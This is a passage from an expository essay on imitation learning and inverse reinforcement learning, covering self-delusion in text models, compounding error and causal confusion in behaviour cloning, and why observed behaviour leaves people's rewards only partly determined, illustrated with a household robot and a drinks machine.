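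The more errors a model's supposed past answers contained, the more errors it made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history of correct answers, but they also got worse as the number of errors in the history increased.

A page full of wrong sums was probably written by someone who is bad at sums, so a model trained to continue text will tend to add more wrong sums. This resembles self-delusion, with the writer's carefulness as the hidden variable. The resemblance is only partial because the numbers themselves were all visible.

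Douglas and colleagues argue that size cannot remove self-delusion itself, since even a perfect predictor of the expert has it. They describe a second confusion, about the model's *future* actions. In their card game, a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose the records come from people who play at random. Half start with a heart, and half of those win, so a quarter of all players win this way. Only one in eight wins by playing three diamonds. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner will do so two thirds of the time. Yet if the model started with a diamond, it would keep choosing diamonds and be certain to win. It chooses this better opening less often because most people in the records who started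 with a diamond did not go on to play two more.

### Does later training help?

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games solves this second problem in the limit. In the card game, the chance that the model opens with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, as more of the recorded games come from a player who follows through.

One experiment tested how retraining affects self-delusion, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten were the same in every game, while those of the last five changed. The experts in the records knew the whole code, so every switch they flipped ended up in the right position. A model trained on these games could learn the first ten settings, but it had to guess the rest and tended to treat its guesses as having opened the lock.

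The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. They measured delusion as the gap between the model's predictions about whether the lock was open and the truth. This gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model was no better at guessing a code it hadn't been given, but it had largely stopped predicting that its guesses had opened the lock.

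Douglas and colleagues expect such repairs to take little training, because the model has already learned most of the task from records. Their experiment doesn't really test this, since the retraining took as many steps as the original training. It does show that a model can lose the delusion without an expert to correct it, as long as it can act and see the results.

Later training also seems to help with the running totals. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and deleting the history helped ordinary models too. The reasoning models may therefore have stayed accurate by ignoring their past answers, without treating them as their own actions.

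### Recognising their own output

To treat its own words differently from other people's, a model must be able to tell them apart. Pretraining gives it little reason to learn this, because all the text comes from elsewhere and the model's outputs don't affect what it reads next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) looks for signs that *post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes this.

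One study measured the entropy of a model's predictions, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many continuations seem plausible. The study gave five assistant models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed the effect clearly after post-training but not after pretraining alone.

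Size mattered here. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily up to about 70 billion.

Asvin G. and Lindsey examined a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of training to see which kind of training produced the effect. The pretrained version did not show it. The effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, but only when the text was laid out as the assistant's turn in a conversation. Training on pairs of replies, with one marked as better, extended it to other layouts. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and received scores for them, then strengthened it.

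The first two of these stages used fixed data, so a model does not need to practise on its own output to start responding to it differently. This counts against the strong claim that passive training can never produce such a distinction. However, people or automatic checks had selected the replies, and the training applied only to the assistant's side of each conversation, so this differs from learning from ordinary records. Asvin G. and Lindsey cannot fully explain why fixed data was enough.

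Part of the mechanism may be simple. A model's own text contains few words that are surprising given its predictions, and unsurprising words lower the entropy of what follows, even in pretrained models. When the researchers artificially shifted the internal signal that tracks surprise, entropy moved with it.

A model's plans also seem to matter. When asked to think of a food and explain its appeal, a post-trained model usually chooses one before its first word. When the researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", the model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the question had asked about haggis.

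Llama-3.1-70B could also report when someone else had written the start of its answer. Its reports depended on stored information about what it had meant to discuss. When the researchers overwrote this information to match the inserted words, the model mostly stopped reporting the insertion.

Models have done less well on other tests of explicit recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and reports that most fell below a 90% baseline when asked whether a text was their own. Their guesses about which of the ten had written it were close to chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. These results are compatible with the entropy effect, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that their model's explicit reports used a different mechanism.

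To solve the prize-or-frog problem, a model must also avoid treating an action as evidence once it has recognised it as an action. Low entropy doesn't show whether the model avoids this, because it can be sure of what it will say next and still be unsure whether that is true. A more direct test would let a model guess that Maxwell wrote the paper, then check whether the guess alone had made it more confident that Maxwell was the author.

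Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the best available. They did not test agents whose own words alternate with files, search results and messages from other people, where confusing acting with observing could do the most harm.

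## Why do copied policies fail once they are in control?

Engineers had trouble with copied behaviour in robots and self-driving cars long before large language models existed. Many trained a policy by behaviour cloning, tested it on held-out recordings, and let it act if it predicted those well too.

A copied policy is trained and checked only on states that the person reached, but once it is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches.

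### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a robot learns to carry a laundry basket down a narrow hallway by watching recordings of Ana. Ana walks down the middle, so every recorded view is from the middle. The robot copies her well but steers wrongly about once in a thousand steps. After a mistake it is close to the wall, where the view is unlike those in the recordings, so it may well steer wrongly again.

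Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from such slips can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, take a task of H steps in which each wrong step costs 1. Let ε be the robot's chance of a wrong action in the states that Ana visits. Until its first mistake the robot sees what she would see, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, everything it does afterwards is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs H, one at step 2 costs H − 1, and so on:

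extra cost ≤ ε·H + ε·(H − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·H(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this comes to about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 on average if each mistake had stayed isolated. Over 200 steps the figures are about 20 and 0.2, so doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong steps, whereas isolated mistakes would only double. This growth is known as *compounding error*.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound as H²ε and notes that errors do grow quadratically in some tasks. It cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The task is like continuing an alternating on-off pattern, where one slip puts every later answer out of phase until a second slip corrects it. With an error rate of 1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about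 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the growth of error with the square of the task's length to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. Ana, the demonstrator, could probably steer back from the wall in two steps, but she never needed to during the recording, so the learner has no example of how to recover. DAgger provides these examples by having her label the states the learner reaches with the correct actions, which takes more of her time.

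### When the square goes away

A cloned policy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need not grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the shortfall grows only in proportion to length if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the same rule covers every step, and the learner's candidate policies include the expert's. The learner must also train with *log loss*, which penalises it by −log p when it gave probability p to the recorded action. If the total reward at stake is also the same for long and short tasks, the shortfall does not grow at all.

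The argument counts whole trips instead of steps. Suppose a candidate policy differs from Ana's choices at least once on 5% of her trips. About ten of 200 recorded trips would then contradict it, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 25,000. A candidate that fits all the recordings therefore almost certainly matches her from start to finish on at least 95% of trips, however long they are. On each of the other trips, it can lose at most R, the maximum total reward for a trip. With n recorded trips and |Π| candidate policies, the expected loss is at most about R·log|Π|/n.

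Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. The gap between the clone and the expert did not widen as the tasks got longer.

These conditions are hard to meet when the expert is a person. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic dependence on the task's length can return when the expert acts partly at random. The policies the learner can choose from may also not include the person's, for instance because the person can see something the learner can't.

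### Actions that nobody can copy exactly

The argument about whole trips also depends on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when the actions are words or button presses. But a policy that chooses a steering angle can get closer and closer to the expert's angle without ever matching it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that in such cases the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance.

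The proof uses two worlds, each with its own expert. In both worlds, the recordings that matter run along the same line and look identical. The learner copies the expert along that line but sometimes slips slightly to one side. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies the slip by 1.5 + a in the first world and by a − 0.875 in the second, where a is the learner's correction.

The slip shrinks in the first world only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a works in both, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which world it is in. With the best compromise, a = −0.3125, the slip grows by about 19% a step in either world and is 31 times as large after 20 steps.

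Each of these environments would have been stable if the learner had done nothing, but copying the expert along the line cancels the effect that limited sideways deviations.

The result covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning. It requires the learned policy to be smooth, to respond only to the present state and to have no randomness that varies with the state. If errors grow on their own even when nobody acts, there are tasks where the lower bound on the error doubles with every step until it reaches a ceiling, whatever kind of policy is learned.

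All of this depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system steady.

In a simulation of the hard case, a plain clone's error on held-back recordings kept falling during training, while its performance in control got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy, since the system recovers when left alone. The best learned policies executed four or eight actions at a time without new observations in between, which gave errors time to die away. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also beat plain cloning. Both techniques are common in robotics, and these results are a reason to use them even when the expert has only one way of doing the task.

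Simchowitz and colleagues also give a condition under which plain cloning is enough. If the recorded states are well spread out and the expert reliably corrects disturbances, the copied policy's error once it is in control grows at most in proportion to the task's length. Adding random jolts while the expert works is one way to get that spread, so slightly disturbed recordings can train a better policy than perfect ones. If Ana's son bumped into the basket now and then, the recordings would include views from near the wall and show how she gets away from it.

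### The brake light

A copied policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong cue, which makes its mistakes systematic. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human driver's braking well, but only the policy with the covered dashboard drives well on the road.

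The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first policy learns from the recordings to brake when the light is on. But once the policy is driving, the light only comes on after the policy has braked. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the car keeps going.

de Haan and colleagues draw the causal graph like this:

(previous state, previous action) → everything visible now → some of it affects the present action

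Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian. A moment later, the pedestrian is still in the road and the car's brake light is on. Only the pedestrian makes the driver keep braking, but the light appears at the same time. The previous state and action are a confounder because they led to both, just as the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain.

A policy that works in new conditions has to match p(A|do(X)), the action the driver would take if someone set the visible variables by hand. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake. But nobody does that in the recordings, so a clone learns only p(A|X), the action the driver tends to take when those variables are observed.

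A more careful analysis of the recordings may not find the true causes. de Haan and colleagues tried a standard test on a simulated car that has to get up a hill. The test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. With those known, the information fell from 0.377 to 0.013 bits for one true cause, from 0.707 to 0.019 for the other, and from 0.654 to 0.027 for the irrelevant variable. The test would have ruled out all three, because the car's present position and speed follow almost exactly from the past, just as the smile never varies separately from Utopamine.

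They then showed that the confusion is easy to produce by adding the expert's previous action to what the clones could see in five simulated tasks. In the three Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the clones, with or without this information, predicted held-back expert actions almost perfectly. But those that had it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better than the ordinary clone did, but scored worse.

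These researchers added the misleading number themselves, but driving data already contain similar cues. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and co-authors, who trained two policies to drive in the video game GTA V. Only one of the two received the car's recent path as input.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-back driving (lower is better) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
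| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 and ±2.55), so they would be weak evidence without the difference in distance. Wang and co-authors also perturbed the expert's driving during data collection. Spreading out the recorded states may limit compounding error, but it evidently did not remove this confusion.

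Held-back recordings are an unreliable test of whether a policy is ready. They contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a policy that exploits those correlations scores well. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose requires trial runs of the policy or questions to the expert.

### Copying the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) argues that many reported failures have the same cause: the clone repeats the expert's previous action. For example, a recording of a car waiting at a red light might contain 299 frames of braking before the driver pulls away. A policy that always repeats the previous recorded action gets every frame right except the one where the light turns green, but when it controls the car, it never pulls away.

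A copied policy can learn to repeat its last action when the expert's actions change slowly and the last action can be inferred from the policy's observations. Two successive camera frames are often enough to infer it. Wen and colleagues tested for this repetition on six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones were more predictable than their experts on all six. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's error was 0.0086 on the expert and 0.0011 on the clone. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started to move, and the more repetitive clones tended to earn less reward.

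Removing the history is a poor solution because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In five of the six tasks, clones that saw two frames did better than clones that saw one.

### When the person sees more than the learner

The experts in those tests received data on the robots' speeds and the forces on them, while the clones received only joint positions. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the expert scored 4,963 and the best clone trained from recordings alone scored 696.

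A cloned policy can estimate speed from two video frames, but it can't learn how a jumper feels from any number of them. Suppose Ana sorts the washing by touch and deals with all the wool first. If the camera footage doesn't distinguish wool from cotton, the best clue to where the next garment goes is where she put the last one. This clue is reliable in the recordings because her last choice carries information about the cloth.

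When the robot takes over, its last choice reflects only its own guess. If it puts the first wool jumper in the dryer, it will probably put the others in as well. The model that opens a box at random and then predicts that it will find the prize makes the same error. Making the robot ignore its last action would stop one bad guess from spreading, but the robot would still be guessing about every garment.

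### What people can add to the recordings

Some remedies don't require the learner to practice further or ask the expert questions after the recordings are finished. They differ mainly in how much extra information a person has to give the learner.

Wen and colleagues use one piece of prior knowledge, that the previous action is an unreliable cue. They train a second network to recover that action from the clone's internal features, and penalise the clone when the second network succeeds. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the clone isn't penalised for keeping information that the two actions share. The hopping robot's score rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A two-legged walker's score rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The improvement was not significant when the learner worked from images.

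A method called OREO needs even less human guidance. It groups the pixels of each image into rough objects and hides some of them at random during training, so the policy can't depend too heavily on any one object. No one specifies which objects matter, and the only guidance is the designer's assumption that objects are the right things to hide.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use the direction of the expert's gaze. They recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. During training, they added a penalty when the areas that most activated the policy's network differed from the areas where the player had looked:

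total loss = cloning loss + λ · gaze loss

Here λ sets the weight of the gaze penalty. The finished policy needs no eye tracker. In versions of the games with the previous action printed on the screen, gaze raised scores by 27.1% over plain cloning on average, compared with 11.3% for OREO. Players have no reason to look at the printed number, so this is just where gaze should help. In the ordinary games both methods gained 13.0%. Using them together gave 29.3% and 21.9%. (The paper's headline figure of about 179% compares the sizes of such gains, not the scores.)

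Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested their method in a driving simulator, where gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. They caution that the method isn't designed to address policies that copy past actions from a history of frames. Gaze also doesn't show which feature of an object a driver used, because someone looking at a car sees its speed and colour at the same time.

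In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask the human teacher for more than demonstrations. Their example is a person teaching a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. "Go to the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl" fit every demonstration equally well. In a linear model, the recorded actions U satisfy U = XW, where X holds the observations and W the weights the robot must learn. If two observations always vary together, there are nonzero weights V with XV = 0, so W + V fits just as well as W. More demonstrations of the same kind will not help the robot distinguish W from W + V.

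The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the action aloud, such as "pick up the cup". While the robot learns, software hides everything in the image except the objects the teacher marked or mentioned. A second stage of training teaches the robot to find the same features in ordinary images, without markers or instructions. People took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers.

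Dai and colleagues report that their robots succeeded more often than robots that had to work out the relevant features for themselves, especially in situations absent from training. People also spent less time teaching overall, because they needed fewer demonstrations. This seems the most promising of these remedies for a household robot, since a few words can rule out an explanation that a thousand more recordings would not. But the teacher must know what they are relying on and mention it, and people often rely on things without noticing.

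### What a copy leaves out

One attraction of cloning as a way to learn values is that it could avoid many mistakes about what people want. Ross and colleagues' bound holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, so if the robot copies Ana closely enough, it will serve whatever she was trying to achieve, even if nobody writes that goal down and the robot never identifies it.

The protection only lasts while the robot stays in situations like Ana's. Suppose the drying rack breaks. The cloned policy still produces an action, because a neural network gives some output for any input, but the recordings didn't determine what that action should be. The robot might hang the jumper in the air where the rack used to be, or it might use the dryer. The policy contains no separate account of what Ana wanted, so the robot can't check either action against her wishes.

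Better cues do not give the robot that explanation. A marker on the rack would show the robot that the rack matters, but not that it matters because Ana wants her jumpers to stay the same size.

Knowing Ana's wishes would not prevent every failure either. The lower bounds for continuous actions also apply to inferred rewards, and a robot that knows exactly what she wants can still steer her basket into the wall. But it could at least compare its remaining options and hang the jumper over the back of a chair.

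## How much of what people want can be recovered from what they do?

A copied policy mixes what Ana wants with how her house works, because she chose every recorded action with her own rack and dryer in mind. A reward function is supposed to contain only what she wants. If the dynamics change, the robot can compute a new policy from the same reward and the new dynamics.

Economists use the same idea to predict the effects of untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so the researchers could not learn the effect of a lower one directly from past records. Instead, they inferred what car owners wanted from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They concluded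 that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of IRL, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But those recommendations were for roads people already used, and the Danish forecasts came from simulations. Neither result shows how well an inferred reward works once the dynamics have actually changed.

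### The drinks machine

Suppose a man uses a drinks machine with two buttons. Pressing the left button (action x) gives him tea (outcome X), and pressing the right one (action y) gives him coffee (outcome Y). He is *noisily rational*, which means that he picks better options more often but not always. The usual formula for this is

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

Here Q(a) is the value to him of action a, including its consequences. The sum runs over all available actions, and β measures how reliably he picks higher-value actions. If β is 1 and the left button is worth 1 point more than the right, he presses the left button with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731.

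He may press the left button because he values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. Or he may be indifferent between the drinks and value pressing the left button itself at 1, perhaps because it is easier to reach. Both rewards predict that he presses it with probability 0.731, so a watcher could record a million drinks without learning which reward is right.

Now a technician swaps the canisters, so that the left button gives coffee. A robot that fetches the man's drinks should press the right button if he values tea, and the left one if he values pressing that button. If he wants tea but the robot has learned that he values pressing the left button, it will bring him coffee every time.

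The watcher could tell these two explanations apart by watching the man use the swapped machine. If he wants tea, he now presses the right button with probability 0.731. If he likes the left button, he still presses the left with probability 0.731. Each press of the right button is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if he wants tea, and each press of the left is about 2.7 times as likely if he likes the left button. If he pressed the right button seven times and the left three times, the evidence would favour tea by about 55 to 1. The watcher would get this evidence without acting, by seeing the same person under two sets of dynamics.

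A third reward also fits the original machine. Rawat and Rust point out that the formula r(s,a) = log π(a|s) fits any such behaviour perfectly. Here it gives −0.313 for the left button and −1.313 for the right, which again differ by 1. This reward is the man's policy in another form, so using it on the swapped machine amounts to behaviour cloning. An IRL method with no further restrictions can therefore return a reward that transfers no better than a copied policy.

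### What behaviour leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how many other rewards would fit each of several kinds of data, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and knows the dynamics. They write the reward as R(s,a,s′), so it can depend on the state s′ that an action leads to.

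A noisily rational person's choices depend only on the average reward of each action over the states it might lead to. The learner can therefore shift reward between those states without changing the predicted choices, as long as the average stays the same. It can also give any reward to a transition that never happens. The two explanations of the man's behaviour differ only in the reward they give to getting coffee from the left button and tea from the right, which were impossible on the original machine.

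The problem remains when every outcome is possible. Suppose the left button gives tea 90% of the time and coffee 10% of the time. If the true rewards are 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, pressing it is worth 0.9 on average. Rewards of 11.8 for tea and −97.2 for coffee also average 0.9. If the machine wears and gives tea only 80% of the time, the true average falls to 0.8, but the average under the second set of rewards falls to −10.

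Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the new dynamics differ from the old for some action, then for any average reward we choose, there is a reward function that fits the old behaviour exactly and gives the action that average under the new dynamics. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add that however small the change in dynamics, a reward function that fits perfectly may be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows.

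The result often sounds worse than it is because it allows rewards of any size. If no drink can be worth more than 1 or less than −1, every reward that fits the old machine predicts an average between 0.8 and 0.91 for the worn one. Limiting what a drink can be worth gives good protection against small changes in the machine, but no protection against the swap, because the rival rewards there were only 0 and 1, already within that limit.

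*Potential shaping* is a second kind of change that behaviour can't reveal:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The change works like a deposit that someone receives on entering a state and pays back on leaving it. Over a whole sequence of states, the deposits cancel except for one at the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. Potential shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as γ stays the same.

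Shaping can do harm if γ changes. Suppose Ana can have 1 point now or walk to a shop and get 1.5 points one step later, and her γ is 0.9. Walking is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so it is the better choice. With a deposit of 10 at the shop, the reward becomes 9 for walking there and −8.5 on leaving with the goods. The total is still 9 − 0.9 × 8.5 = 1.35. Her family then buys a more patient robot, with a γ of 0.99. Under the true reward, walking is now worth 1.485. Under the shaped reward it is worth 9 − 0.99 × 8.5 = 0.585, so the robot takes the 1 point now, even though it is more patient than Ana.

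People may not have a single discount factor γ. Much research in psychology suggests that they discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that IRL generally can't infer enough about such a person's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

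Economists usually write the reward as r(s,a), without the next state. This means reward can't be shifted between outcomes, but it makes potential shaping more dangerous, because a reward for arriving in a state becomes a reward for the action that used to lead there. Rawat and Rust explain that two rewards related in this way predict the same behaviour under the old dynamics and different behaviour under new ones. Similarly, valuing tea and valuing the left button predict the same behaviour only while the left button delivers tea.

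Behaviour also doesn't show the reward of any state that the person could never reach. If Ana's washing machine can't boil clothes, the record of her behaviour contains nothing about how she would feel if it did. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states in a new environment are very different, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

### Why mistakes are informative

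A perfectly rational person who prefers tea presses the left button every time, whether tea is better by 1 point or by a thousandth of a point. The noisily rational man presses it 73.1% of the time, and we can infer from this percentage how strong his preference is.

If the robot will work in the same environment with the same discount factor, this is enough. Skalse and Abate show that unlimited data from a noisily rational person give the right ranking of all policies there, despite everything the data leave open. Data from a perfectly rational person give only the best policies, which may not help a robot that can't carry them out and has to choose among the rest. (Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour leave even less open, but someone has to make the comparisons.)

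The learner can infer how much the man cares about tea from the percentage only if it knows β, which measures how reliably he chooses. A man who cares twice as much about tea but chooses half as reliably also presses the left button 73.1% of the time.

Extra assumptions can reduce the number of rewards that fit. A common one fixes the reward of a single *anchor action* in every state, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero. The learner can then calculate the rewards of all the other actions. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict behaviour after a change. In Ana's house, the assumption is wrong when there is a basket of wet clothes, because they start to smell if nothing is done.

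The learner could instead assume that people care only about which states they end up in. It would then conclude that the man wants tea. This assumption seems sensible for drinks machines, but it rules out caring about how something gets done. The learner would conclude that someone who cooks for pleasure only wants dinner, and a robot might then take over the cooking.

### Two sets of dynamics

The drinks machine example suggests watching people in more than one environment instead. Earlier researchers had proved that two experts can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the experts have the same reward but act under different dynamics that meet a certain algebraic condition, and if the learner knows both their policies exactly. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

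In practice a learner has only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the algebraic condition is then too weak. Their example has a good state and a bad one. In the first environment, the experts' actions have no effect on which state comes next, and in the second they have almost none. The experts therefore choose nearly at random in both, and the opposite of their reward fits their choices almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions decide whether an agent stays in the good state, an agent with the reversed reward tends to leave it.

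Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle between the two sets of dynamics. The angle matters much as it does when a sailor locates a ship by taking bearings on two lighthouses. Each bearing gives a line, and the ship is where the two lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a tiny error in either bearing can move the crossing point by miles.

One environment similarly narrows the reward down to a family of rewards that would all produce the same behaviour there. A second environment gives a second family, and the true reward belongs to both. The angle θ measures how differently the two families are oriented, ignoring the constant that no environment can reveal. Their theorem limits the loss under any new dynamics:

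loss under new dynamics ≤ error in fitting the experts / (K · sin²(θ/2))

The constant K depends on the problem. sin²(θ/2) is 0.5 when θ is 90° and about 0.0076 when θ is 10°, so the same fitting error allows a loss about 66 times as large at 10°.

They tested this in a simulated grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind, and stronger wind made their dynamics differ more. They then used the learned reward in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped. The reward transferred better to both when the experts' dynamics differed more.

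One expert may be enough for small changes, as with the worn drinks machine. A second theorem limits the loss when the new dynamics are close to the expert's and the possible rewards are bounded. Both guarantees are loose. K can be so small that the learner has to fit the experts extremely well before the theorem gives a useful bound. K also shrinks as the experts make fewer mistakes, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

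The useful second environment for Ana's robot would be a house where the dryer doesn't shrink wool. If she tumble-dries her jumpers there, she was using the rack at home to protect them from shrinking. If she still hangs them up, she probably had another reason, such as avoiding fluff. Watching a thousand more washes at home would not reveal her reason. Watching a neighbour who owns a gentler dryer would help only if the neighbour wants the same things as Ana, since the theorem applies only when both experts share one reward. Demonstrations take up an expert's time, so Villin and colleagues study how to choose which dynamics to demonstrate in.

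### Moving a reward with limited data

Even after the learner has settled on one of the rewards that fit, it still has to estimate that reward from a limited record and then use it somewhere else. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this step. The learner has expert demonstrations from a *source* environment. From the *target* environment, it has only records of actions and what followed, with no rewards, and the people who acted there need not be experts.

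In both environments, a *Bellman equation* defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. With limited data, a learner's estimates rarely satisfy this equation exactly, and the difference between the two sides is the *residual*.

The obvious method first estimates the reward from the source, then treats that estimate as exact when solving the target equation. Any residual from the first stage carries over into the target reward. The *coupled* method of Hao and colleagues solves both equations together. In effect, it works out how the source residual would distort the target values and adds a term that cancels the distortion, so a small residual has almost no effect on them. Errors in the estimated source dynamics and gaps in the target data still affect the target values, so the coupled method may not perform better on every dataset.

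The coupled method's guarantee requires both the target and the source records to include the situations and actions that the best target policy would produce. The source records must include them because the method passes information back from the target to the source. The two-stage method's condition is also demanding, because the source records must cover whatever the target records contain.

A learner needs less data to explain an expert's behaviour in the original setting than to transfer the learned reward to a new agent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* that a learner can recover a reward that explains the expert nearly as well as possible if its data on the environment's dynamics cover the states and actions the expert visits. Transfer needs data on the states and actions the new agent will visit, which a careful expert may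 have avoided.

Hao and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator had 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, its discount factor and how random its best policy was. The target data contained 25,000 episodes, but the hardest test used only 2,500 expert episodes.

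| | Two-stage method | Coupled method |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the value of actions | 5.413 | 3.173 |
| Squared error in the value of states | 83.38 | 6.739 |
| Regret (value lost by following the learned policy) | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled method was much better at estimating how well patients would do, reducing the error in the value of states by 92%. But the treatments it chose were hardly better, with regret falling by less than 2%. Accurate values are still useful, for example to a doctor deciding whether to trust the system.

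The test does not address the problem that different rewards can fit the same behavior. Hao and colleagues used giving no treatment as the anchor action and say they study what happens after someone has chosen one of the rewards that fit. If that choice is wrong, a better estimator will transfer the wrong reward to the new hospital more accurately.

### When people are not rational

All these results assume that the learner knows how a person's wants lead to their actions, and they usually also assume that the person understands the dynamics. If the technician had swapped the canisters without telling anyone, the man would at first have kept pressing the left button because he wanted tea, and a watcher would have concluded that he liked the button.

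Researchers who assume they know what people want can infer what those people believe from what they do, or the reverse. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed the server wants to win the game. The researchers could then use where players aimed their serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances. People's goals are rarely so clear outside sport.

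In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about a person's rationality. They describe the person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

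Their first theorem says that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward whatever. At least four kinds of pair fit everything Ana does:

- She wants her clothes dry and her jumpers the same size, and she is fairly good at getting what she wants.
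- She wants nothing, and acts as she does out of pure habit.
- She wants only to perform exactly the actions that she performs, and she does so perfectly.
- She wants damp clothes and tiny jumpers, and she is as bad at getting them as the first Ana is good at avoiding them.

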